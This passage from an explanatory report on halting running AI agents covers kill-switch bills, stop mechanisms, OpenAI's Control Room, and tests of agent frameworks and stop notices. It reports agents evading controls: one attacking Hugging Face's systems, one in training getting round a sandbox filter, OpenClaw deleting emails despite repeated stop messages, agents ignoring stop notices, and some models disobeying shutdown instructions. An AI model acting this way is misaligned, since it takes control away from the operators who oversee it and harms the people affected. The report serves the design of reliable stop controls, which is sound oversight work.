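The other four binding instruments mostly deal with services. China's rules, for instance, let regulators order a provider to suspend a service, and a Californian law requires a provider to revoke the licence of a customer who has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies that allow them to delay or withhold a model, but Perez finds nothing in them on stopping a model that is already running.

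An official still has to know which system to stop. Neither the Korean nor the Vietnamese power would have been much use against the Hugging Face attack while nobody knew whose agents were responsible.

The United States has no law for stopping a running AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, but neither law gives anyone the power to interrupt the model. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary, and Perez finds no mention in the accord of halting a system.

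The US government has nevertheless caused one large stop by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, which presumably also stopped any agents running on them. It made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July.

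### Two proposals in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model from producing output, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

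The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of an instruction to shut down, unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and an AI system hiding its actions from monitoring. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order itself, and Homeland Security would have no direct access to its servers.

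The shop in the refund example would be far too small for the bill to cover. But if its agent ran on a covered model, the Secretary could order the model's provider to suspend the shop's account without affecting the provider's other customers.

The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises this question and adds that the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, but OpenAI had not released the model involved. Supporters could reply that an attack on another company's live systems is no longer a test, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment.

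The bill also would not have made OpenAI notice any sooner, because its 15-day reporting period starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. If that rule had applied, OpenAI's period would have started on 20 July and ended on 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, criticises the bill on similar grounds. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The July attack supports his point about speed, since it was over in three days. But the duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism doesn't depend on how fast officials act, and a company could use the mechanism on its own as soon as it noticed a fault.

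Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in advanced AI models but let the companies decide whether to use it. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for prescribing drugs. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected that idea as a delay. Kennedy's bill would not have shortened the nine days in July either, because OpenAI could already stop its agents once it knew what they were doing.

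Neither proposal was likely to pass that autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills before Congress, none with a date for a vote. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably in the session after them.

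Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, although Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers and Lieu will be in the House leadership, but that it is unclear what form AI legislation will take.

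## Choosing how to stop the agent

The 737 MAX's cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. An agent's operator usually has several ways to stop it, which differ in what they preserve and what they leave running.

Builders of industrial machinery have long faced a similar choice. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the motors, and the machine coasts or brakes to a halt. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then removes the power. A category 2 stop does the same but leaves the power on. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Cutting the power immediately isn't always safer, since a heavy drum may spin much longer without power than if its motor slowed it down.

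For an AI agent, a kill is roughly a category 0 stop, an orderly termination is category 1 and a pause is category 2. A freeze doesn't fit any category, because it is as abrupt as category 0 but keeps everything the agent needs to resume. A more important difference is that actions an agent has already started can still go through after a kill, whereas a saw can't cut anything once its blade has stopped.

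Perez classifies the ways to stop an AI agent by what they take away from it. Hard stops revoke the agent's identity and authorisations, while soft stops withdraw its permissions or its access to tools. A stop could also act in the hardware that runs the model. Stopping the agent in one place can leave its activity running in another, so Perez wants the law to require a working stop at every place where someone could halt it.

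The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Stop | Where it acts | What it preserves | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Runtime or receiving service | Everything | The agent, more slowly |
| Pause | Runtime | History and memory | Programs that earlier tool calls started |
| Freeze | Operating system or virtual machine | Memory, exactly as it was | Other companies' work on requests already sent |
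| Orderly termination | Runtime, with its cooperation | Whatever the runtime saves before it exits | Programs on other machines |
| Kill | Operating system | Only what is already on disk | Programs on other machines, and sometimes local ones that the agent started |
| Blocking model access | The servers that run the model | The runtime and its memory | The runtime, including tool calls the model has already requested |
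| Cutting the network | Firewall or network equipment | Local processes and memory | Local programs and outside services |
| Cutting power | The machine or data centre | Only what is on disk, possibly damaged | Everything on other machines |

### Rate limits and pauses

The runtime enforces a rate limit by counting the agent's tool calls and holding back any that exceed the cap. A cap of two refunds a minute would slow the refund agent from its full speed of 1,200 refunds an hour to 120. A rate limit suits an operator who suspects a fault but isn't sure, because the agent can still do some useful work while they investigate. If there is a fault, the agent keeps making mistakes, but at a tenth of the speed. The shop could also set a limit with its payment provider, which would still apply if the runtime's counter failed.

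When the runtime pauses an agent, it lets the current tool call finish, records the result and makes no further calls to the model. No calls are pending at that point, so the runtime's record of what the agent has done should be complete. The drawback is that if the agent has just started a 20-minute data export, the pause won't take effect until the export finishes.

The shop also has to decide where in the work to pause. If the runtime pauses between any two steps, a worker may have recorded a refund that it hasn't paid. If it waits for each worker to finish its current refund, the pause takes up to about nine seconds longer but leaves no refund half done. The workers may make up to three more payments in that time. If the agent is paying the wrong people, the shop is probably better off with half-finished refunds, because correcting its own database is much easier than getting money back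 from a customer.

### Freezing the agent

A freeze stops the agent wherever it is in its task. On Linux and similar operating systems, programs can receive short notifications called signals. The signal SIGSTOP makes the operating system suspend a process, and the process can't block or ignore it. The process then gets no processor time until another signal, SIGCONT, lets it continue from the instruction where it stopped.

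An agent may consist of many processes, and an operator who suspends them one by one can miss a process that starts in the meantime. If the agent runs in a container, a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest, Linux can freeze the whole group together. An operator can also suspend the entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, if the agent runs in one.

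Many virtual-machine systems can also take a snapshot, a copy of the machine's memory, processor state and disk. The operator can restore it later, sometimes on different hardware. Taking a snapshot doesn't necessarily stop the machine, which may carry on as soon as the copy is finished.

Suppose the shop freezes a worker just after it sends a payment request. The provider makes the payment and replies. If the shop froze only the worker's processes, the operating system can still receive the reply and hold it until the worker resumes. If the shop froze the whole virtual machine, nothing on it can receive the reply, and the connection eventually times out. The worker may then resume without knowing whether the customer has received the money.

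Time also passes outside while a process is frozen, so after a two-hour freeze, for example, the refund agent's access token has expired. The token would also expire during a two-hour pause, but the runtime carries out the pause itself and can plan for that. A frozen process can detect the gap only afterwards, by checking the clock.

### Terminating the agent

An operator who doesn't need the agent to resume can terminate its processes. One way is to send another signal, SIGTERM, which tells a program to exit but doesn't force it to. A well-written runtime then finishes or abandons its current step, saves the conversation history and closes its connections, but a badly written or faulty one can ignore the signal.

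For this reason, software that manages containers usually sets a deadline. By default, Docker, a common tool for running containers, waits ten seconds after SIGTERM and then sends SIGKILL, which no process can block. Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, waits 30 seconds by default. Ten seconds would usually be enough for a refund worker to finish its current refund, but with little time to spare.

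SIGKILL gives the runtime no chance to save anything. If the conversation history was only in memory, the operator loses the best record of what the agent was trying to do. Some external systems may undo unfinished work automatically. A database normally discards uncommitted changes when a program's connection breaks, but a payment provider does not cancel a payment when the program that requested it is killed.

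An immediate kill makes sense when the agent is doing serious damage or when the operator no longer trusts the runtime. An orderly termination depends on the runtime's shutdown code, so it is a poor choice if an attacker may have changed that code.

All these signals go to the runtime and never reach the model. SIGTERM is a request, but to conventional software programmed to respond in a fixed way.

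### Blocking the model: OpenAI's Control Room

An agent's loop can't continue without replies from the model, so whoever runs the model can halt the agent without touching the operator's computers. OpenAI did this in its own research clusters after the July attack on Hugging Face, pausing its most advanced models for runs that could execute code.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November 2026, describes a permanent system for stopping research jobs, including those that train or test agents. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

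1. When a researcher starts a job, it obtains a unique ID from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the system that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the job's ID. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engines refuse its further requests.

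OpenAI says this prevents further output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay comes from a cache that helps the system handle the volume of requests. Presumably, an engine can reuse a recent permission for a short time instead of checking again. The company says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because individual teams write the code for research jobs and change it often. A stop that depended on this code would have to work in every version of it. The engines have far fewer versions, and a job with broken code still has to go through them to reach a model.

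If Control Room fails, the engines reject all requests. This fail-safe design would halt healthy jobs along with faulty ones, which OpenAI can accept because research jobs can wait.

The 35 seconds cover only cutting off access to the model, not the time needed to detect a problem and decide to intervene, and OpenAI has published no independent test results. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model. If the model's last reply started a program on another machine, Control Room doesn't stop that program. Control Room also doesn't cover the models that OpenAI serves to customers, so the shop could not use it to stop the refund agent. OpenAI says it already has other ways to take those models down.

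### Cutting the network or the power

Cutting an agent's network connection stops new requests to the database, the payment provider and the email service. It also blocks the model if that runs on somebody else's servers. A firewall can do this selectively, for example by blocking everything except the operator's own connection. Without that exception, operators may lock themselves out of a machine on which the agent's local programs are still deleting files. After a network cut, the runtime may also keep trying to reconnect, and it may resend its requests as soon as the connection returns.

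Cutting power stops everything running on one machine, including other people's work if they share it. Anything held only in memory is lost, and files that a program was writing may be incomplete. A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can't cut their power itself. The closest it can get is to have the provider shut down its virtual machine.

The problem is larger for the most capable systems, which run on many computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that these systems also cannot be shut off at a single point, so companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents and shut down the resources they need.

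### How many actions get through

However the operator stops the agent, some actions will get through first. A simple formula gives the number:

$$N = r\,(t_n + t_d + t_e) + F$$

Here $r$ is the rate at which the agent acts, $t_n$ is the time it takes someone to notice the fault, $t_d$ is the time to decide on a stop, $t_e$ is the time for the stop to take effect, and $F$ is the number of actions already under way that still complete.

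Suppose the refund agent starts paying the wrong customers. The shop notices after 6 minutes and takes 2 minutes to decide, and the stop takes effect in 35 seconds, the maximum that OpenAI gives for Control Room. At 20 refunds a minute,

$$20 \times \left(6 + 2 + \tfrac{35}{60}\right) \approx 172$$

refunds go out, plus up to three payments in flight. With a limit of two refunds a minute already in place, the total falls to about 17 before in-flight actions.

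| Stage | Time | Refunds at 20 a minute | Refunds at 2 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 min | 120 | 12 |
| Deciding | 2 min | 40 | 4 |
| Taking effect | 35 s | About 12 | About 1 |

An instantaneous stop would have prevented only 12 of the 172 refunds, while an alarm after one minute instead of six would have prevented 100. If it takes minutes to notice a problem, the shop loses little by choosing a stop that takes a few seconds longer but leaves its records in better order. A slower stop can do much more harm with a faster agent, since one that sends 100 emails a second would send 3,500 in 35 seconds.

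OpenAI's experience in September 2026 shows how long a decision can take. An agent in training got around a weak filter on its sandbox and sent queries to an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, a monitor raised the alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and there was confusion about whether to stop it. Somebody killed it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The refund agent could issue 3,000 refunds in that time. OpenAI said it was correcting these gaps.

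Perez cites a study in which a simple automatic monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they occurred. Each refund worker completes a step about every three seconds, so the shop would have 9 to 12 seconds' warning. That is too little time for an employee to do much, and a stop that took 35 seconds would come too late. The warning would help if the runtime paused the worker without waiting for a person.

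The formula treats every action as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If only one refund in ten goes to the wrong customer, about 17 of the 172 payments are bad. But an agent can delete the customer database in a single action. A rate limit would hardly help in that case, so the runtime would have to block the deletion or hold it for approval.

### Asking the agent to stop

The formula also requires that the stop eventually takes effect, which may not happen if the operator types "stop" in the chat. The model receives that message along with the original task and all the results so far, and if it replies with another tool call, the runtime executes the call as usual. An enforced stop doesn't depend on the model's reply, because the runtime no longer calls the model.

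In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work with its user's email. AI Productivity reports that the agent deleted 200 of her emails while she watched from her phone. She sent three messages telling it to stop, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on until she ran to her computer and killed it there. Intelligibberish (2026) adds that the agent had lost an earlier safety instruction during routine memory management. When a conversation gets too long for a model to read, a runtime may replace older parts with a summary, which can leave out something important.

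Both accounts are second-hand, so details such as the number of emails are less certain than the general course of events. Yue could only send messages to the model from her phone, but she was able to stop it from her computer by killing the program that was running it. Intelligibberish therefore goes too far in treating the case as proof that nobody can reliably halt an autonomous system mid-task. A stop control on the phone that acted on the same program would probably have saved many of the emails.

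AI Productivity calls it especially unsettling that the agent later admitted receiving her instructions and violating them. The admission is weak evidence about why the agent kept going. A model asked about its past behaviour produces a plausible answer from the conversation, and this conversation contained both the instructions and the deletions.

Messages also have the opposite problem, because an agent may obey the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges on the instructions of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

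### An experiment on halting agents mid-task

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested how often agents obey a request to stop. Each agent had a harmless job on a server, which was to check the disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice telling it to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

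In half the trials, the notice appeared at the end of the output from the agent's command, as if the server had sent it. In the other half, it was a message in the conversation. The first agents used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Munirathinam later repeated the test of notices in command output with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and again with GPT-4o-mini for comparison.

| Model | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the notice |
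|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

None of the 40 agents in the first experiment stopped. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. When the notice was in the conversation, they always mentioned it, but only after finishing. Every agent that received no notice finished the job, including those using Gemini, so the notice probably caused Gemini's 16 stops.

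A model has good reason to ignore instructions in a command's output, because attackers can hide instructions there. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could imitate the notice. But that risk doesn't explain why the OpenAI models carried on after reading the notice in the conversation. They may have continued because they were only reading information and had little reason to think that finishing would hurt anyone. An agent that was deleting files might stop more readily, though Yue's experience gives little reason to expect it.

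Munirathinam then added a program to the runtime that searched the result of every tool call for the notice and ended the loop as soon as it found one. This test used a simulated task and six models from four companies, including Anthropic's more recent Claude Sonnet 5. The program stopped all 120 agents. Without it, only 28 of 120 stopped on receiving the same notice, and 20 of those used Gemini. None of the other five models stopped in more than 5 of its 20 trials. The agents without the program carried out 195 further actions in total.

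The result of 120 out of 120 doesn't measure how the models behave, because the program never gave them another turn. As Munirathinam says, the stop was guaranteed by design, and the trials only checked that the program worked. It did, and it caused no false stops in 60 runs without a notice. The program looks only at the results of tool calls inside the loop, so it can't stop something that runs elsewhere or interrupt a tool call that hasn't returned.

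The agents were better at not starting than at stopping partway. In a separate experiment, they saw a notice when they connected to the server that automated access was prohibited. Across four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agents withdrew in 66 of 80 trials, or 82.5 per cent. A version of the notice asking them to proceed slowly made no measurable difference to the number of commands they ran. A shop that wants its agent to make no more than two refunds a minute should therefore enforce that limit in the runtime.

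None of these tests involved an agent trying to avoid a stop, but in other tests some models have disobeyed instructions to let themselves be shut down.

### Whether to redirect the agent instead

Many developers would like operators to redirect a faulty agent when they can and kill it only when they must. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, the outcome of a meeting on AI safety research, contains the most detailed version of this view. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists ten principles. Under the interruptibility principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so.

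They ask developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning loop and to provide a way of redirecting an agent without ending the whole job. They also ask for a series of increasingly severe measures, from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination. The organisation that deploys the agent should decide in advance how serious an anomaly has to be for each measure. A Singaporean government case study of OpenClaw likewise advises running a kill switch on a separate system that the agent can't change.

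Several organisations have published designs along these lines. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework has a "containment ladder" that starts with rate limits on tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources and ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, distinguishes between stopping, passing the problem to a person and retrying with a revised plan. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, can redirect the agent while it works. These organisations are describing how their own designs let an operator redirect an agent, and their descriptions are not evidence that redirecting produces better results than a kill.

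Still, redirecting keeps the conversation history, which may represent hours of work, and it can avoid leaving a job in a dangerous condition. If an agent has switched off a firewall, telling it to switch the firewall back on and then stop is much better than killing it immediately. Munirathinam's notice allows this too, since it lets an agent take the smallest step needed to leave things in a safe state. Operators may also step in sooner if they won't lose the whole job by doing so. Anthropic's data on its users, which Bengio and colleagues cite, show that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupt it more often.

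The main weakness of redirecting is that it relies on the model to follow the new instruction. Munirathinam mentions a 2026 study by Zou and colleagues in which even strong models had difficulty with long web-browsing tasks when users added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. If an attacker's instructions have reached the conversation history, the model may follow them instead of the operator's new message.

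To redirect an agent, the operator also needs at least a rough idea of what it is doing wrong. If the agent keeps working while they find out, they are in much the same position as a flight crew, who have to diagnose a problem while the aircraft is flying. Pausing the agent first gives the operator time to read its history. They can then add a correction and let it resume, or terminate it if the history looks too badly damaged to trust.

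The shop could do this with the refund agent and keep a limit of two refunds a minute for the first hour after it resumes. If the correction didn't work and the shop took as long as before to notice and stop the agent, it would have about 17 more wrong payments to recover, plus any still being processed.

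## Making the stop hold across parallel actions and many agents

Pausing or cancelling an agent works only if the runtime then holds back everything the agent has started. Most developers rely for this on a *framework*, ready-made software that supplies the loop and the controls for pausing and cancelling it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found that in each of them, some actions could still go through after an operator had apparently stopped them.

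### What operators expect of a stop

Many frameworks can also pause an agent to ask for a person's approval, for example before a refund above a certain size. Khan sets out what an operator would expect in four situations:

- During a pause for approval, the agent does nothing that the pause is meant to hold back.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- When the agent resumes, it doesn't repeat work it has already done.
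- Once the runtime reports that a run has ended, through cancellation or a time limit, no further action from that run takes effect.

Khan infers this promise from the names of the controls and from how the frameworks' developers describe them, since the developers never formally specified it. LangGraph's documentation, for instance, describes its pause as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", which sounds like a halt to the whole workflow. Khan lets the developers decide whether each gap is a bug or a design choice.

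Khan tested the frameworks without an AI model. For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could reveal a fault. Each action in it only added a line to a log, so Khan could see when the action ran and how many times. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure, so every test had a yes-or-no result. The six frameworks were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

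### Actions that run during a pause

A model can request several tool calls in one reply, and the runtime may carry them out at the same time. Suppose the refund agent needs approval for large refunds.

1. In a single reply, the model requests a large refund and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way.
2. The runtime starts both, and the refund waits for approval.
3. The email goes out.
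4. An employee rejects the refund, but the customer already has the email.

Khan calls this a sibling leak and ranks it as the most serious failure. It happened in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action. CrewAI asks for a person's comments only after a tool has run, so it has no prior approval step to test.

The second action finishes before the framework gives control to anyone who could respond, so a quicker employee could not have prevented it. Khan tried pauses of up to two seconds in LangGraph, and the action went through in all 20 trials at each length.

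LangGraph groups the branches of a workflow into steps and runs everything in a step together. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through it, each with one approval request, to find out which actions the stop fails to prevent.

| Position of the action | Ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| Parallel branch, same step as the approval request | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel branch, later step | 0 of 331 |
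| After the approval request on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph therefore finishes its current step during the pause but starts nothing new. In an ordinary pause, the runtime also lets the current tool call finish. This rarely matters if the operator only wants time to look at the history, but it matters much more if the pause is meant to prevent a particular action in the current step.

### Work repeated on resuming

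Resuming an agent can also cause trouble, depending on how the framework saves its place.

1. One block of code issues a customer a voucher, then asks an employee to approve a refund.
2. LangGraph saves its place and pauses.
3. The employee approves the refund.
4. LangGraph runs the block again from its first line, and the customer gets a second voucher.

Both versions of LangGraph do this, and its documentation mentions it. The LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks keep the results of finished work and didn't repeat it. Khan could not run this test on CrewAI.

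A crash can have the same effect. Khan reported a bug in LangGraph in which a crash at the wrong moment makes a finished task run again on some computers but not others. Several other developers reproduced the bug. An idempotency key on the voucher request would prevent the second voucher, as long as the voucher service checks such keys.

### Actions that land after a cancellation

A tool that waits for an outside service often runs on its own *thread*, a separate line of execution within a program. Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside, so a cancellation can go like this:

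1. A worker calls the payment function, which runs on its own thread.
2. The operator cancels the run, and the runtime reports that it has stopped.
3. The thread carries on and sends the payment.

All five Python frameworks allowed this. Khan also tested three of them with the tool written as asynchronous code, which returns control to the runtime while it waits, and all three cancelled cleanly. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous code kept running, because the framework cannot interrupt it in JavaScript. So whether the cancel button works can depend on a programming detail that the operator never sees.

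Time limits can fail in the same way. The runtime may report that a payment timed out at its 30-second limit, but the thread may still make the payment at 32 seconds. Anyone who believes the report and tries again will pay twice, unless the provider recognises the repeat.

The table gives the results for all six frameworks.

| Framework | Action runs during approval pause | Work repeated on resuming | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
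|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a thread | No |
| CrewAI | No such pause | Not tested | Yes, on a thread | Lands before the late report |

The OpenAI framework doesn't allow a time limit on a function it can't interrupt, which prevents payments from going through after a timeout. CrewAI reports the timeout only after the function has finished, so the operator waits past the deadline and the action happens anyway. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan tested them with a deadline set in ordinary Python code.

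### How often real models trigger the leak

A sibling leak can happen only when a model requests several actions at once. Khan gave four models three tasks that tended to prompt such requests, and ran each model 300 times with LangGraph. An action went ahead during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or 18 per cent.

| Model | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
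| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 |

Whenever a model produced the pattern, the action leaked. Khan admits that this is not very surprising, because tests without a model had already shown that LangGraph would let the action through.

The layout of the test workflow matters too. Khan looked for replies that combined a consequential action, such as a transfer, with a harmless one, such as a look-up. The workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on another. If a developer attaches the approval request to the transfer itself, the transfer waits and only the look-up runs during the pause. The risk comes mainly from replies that request two consequential actions at once, like the refund and the email.

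Khan found few of those in more realistic work. τ-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline, so it is a fair stand-in for the refund agent. GPT-4o and Claude mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. None of the 71 replies that requested a change also requested a look-up. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 such replies, and Claude never did.

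How often an agent requests several actions at once seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent parts, such as releasing a program and announcing it, the model requested both in one reply in all 500 runs. Khan chose those jobs because they had two parts, so the result doesn't show how common such jobs are. But in 60 of 165 τ-bench tasks, the reference solution requires at least two changes.

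Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 relevant ones. Some described repeated work or failed cancellations, but none described an action that went through while someone was deciding whether to allow it. Such cases may be rare, or operators may not have noticed them. The evidence suggests that the gap seldom matters now, mostly because of how current models behave, but a new model that behaves differently could suddenly make it matter.

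The simplest protection is to carry out one tool call at a time. τ-bench's agent does this by ignoring all but the first call in each reply. A research agent that reads 50 web pages would become much slower, but a refund worker would barely slow down, because it has to record, pay and email in that order anyway.

### What Temporal fixes

Developers who want more reliable agents often use Temporal, a system for running long workflows that survive crashes. Temporal records every completed action and its result. After a crash, it rebuilds the workflow from this record without repeating those actions.

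Khan ran the same four tests on Temporal. It prevented repeated work, since an action that finished before the pause did not run again when Khan forced Temporal to rebuild the workflow from its history. But the sibling leak remained, and a parallel action ran while the workflow was waiting for approval. Temporal's makers never suggest that a parallel action would wait.

Whether an action stopped when cancelled depended on how the developer had written it. A long-running action in Temporal can send regular signals, called heartbeats, and learns of a cancellation through them. An action that sent heartbeats stopped, while the same action without them finished after the cancellation. Actions that had passed their time limit also went through. A shop that moved its refund agent to Temporal would still need a way to hold payments back.

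### Holding actions at an external gate

Khan argues that when several actions can run at once, there are only three possibilities: the framework makes the others wait until someone has decided, it lets some of them through during a pause, or something checks each action just before it takes effect. A framework's developers could build in that check, but Khan instead wrote SoundGate, a small separate program that works with any of the six frameworks.

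Each tool that changes something gets a wrapper, about 20 lines of Python, which asks SoundGate for permission before the tool acts. The request contains the ID of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through these rules in order:

1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released an action with this run ID and key, refuse the repeat.
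3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A thread that survives a cancellation can still try to send its payment, but the first rule blocks the payment. The second rule would stop the extra voucher. The third and fourth rules make an approval pause hold, as long as the developer marks every consequential action as needing approval, including the email in the refund example.

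With SoundGate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. Khan also tested whether it interferes with legitimate work. In 20 τ-bench conversations, it released all 20 changes the agent requested, after immediate approval, and typically added about a millisecond to each. Twenty is a small number, and Khan designed both the tests and the repair, so independent results would be more convincing.

The guarantee holds only if every action that can change something passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*. If a developer forgets to wrap one tool, that tool bypasses SoundGate. An operator can guard against this by having the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which somebody will probably notice. Tools that act without the network, for example by writing to a shared file,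 need separate restrictions.

If the tools can't reach SoundGate, the wrappers don't act, which makes the gate fail-safe like OpenAI's Control Room. SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released. While SoundGate holds one action, the agent keeps running and may plan its next steps assuming the action will go ahead.

### Work that outlives the agent

The operator has to tell SoundGate which run to cancel, but one agent can set off work in many places.

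- **Child agents.** An agent can hand part of its job to another agent. In the design that *Quine* (2026) presents, each agent is an ordinary process on the computer and can start children that work in the background. A child gets its own task and a copy of its parent's conversation history. On Linux, killing the parent does not normally kill such a child. An agent can also replace itself with a fresh copy that has the same task and an empty history.
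- **Queued jobs.** Many systems keep waiting work in a shared list, from which any free worker takes the next item. Jobs that an agent added before it stopped are still on the list.
- **Scheduled tasks.** An agent may have arranged for a program to run at midnight, and the computer's scheduler will run it whether or not the agent still exists.
- **Automatic restarts.** A *supervisor* is a program that watches other programs and replaces any that die. Kubernetes normally does this with containers. A supervisor can't tell a crash from a deliberate kill unless somebody has told it to expect one.

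Stopping an agent can start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If the signal keeps a necessary service running, a trusted replacement has to take over first.

Lu proposes a coordinated shutdown for AI agents that may behave unexpectedly during testing. The test environment records everything each agent starts or delegates, in a place the agents can't alter. To stop an agent, a controller looks up all the related work, cancels what is running or waiting, disables schedules and withdraws access. A separate program then checks that no processes or pending tasks remain. Lu offers this as a design and reports no trials of it.

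If the record is incomplete, the operator may have to stop unrelated work too, to be sure of catching everything. Agents can also influence each other without one starting the other. In the Hugging Face attack, according to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged messages on a board of their own. A list of which agents started which would not have shown those links.

Even one runtime on one computer can lose track of its work. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) drew up a 30-item checklist for such software and applied it to Crewroom, a runtime Joshi had built. Crewroom met 11 items and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five. Crewroom passed a test of the stopping item's central rule, that no new tool call or model request starts after a stop, but failed the item because of another part.

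Joshi also describes how a command can get lost. The runtime starts the command while the model's reply is still arriving, but the connection then drops and the runtime discards the reply. The command keeps running under an ID that the model never received, so the agent will not list it when an operator asks what is running.

### Why there is no single moment of stopping

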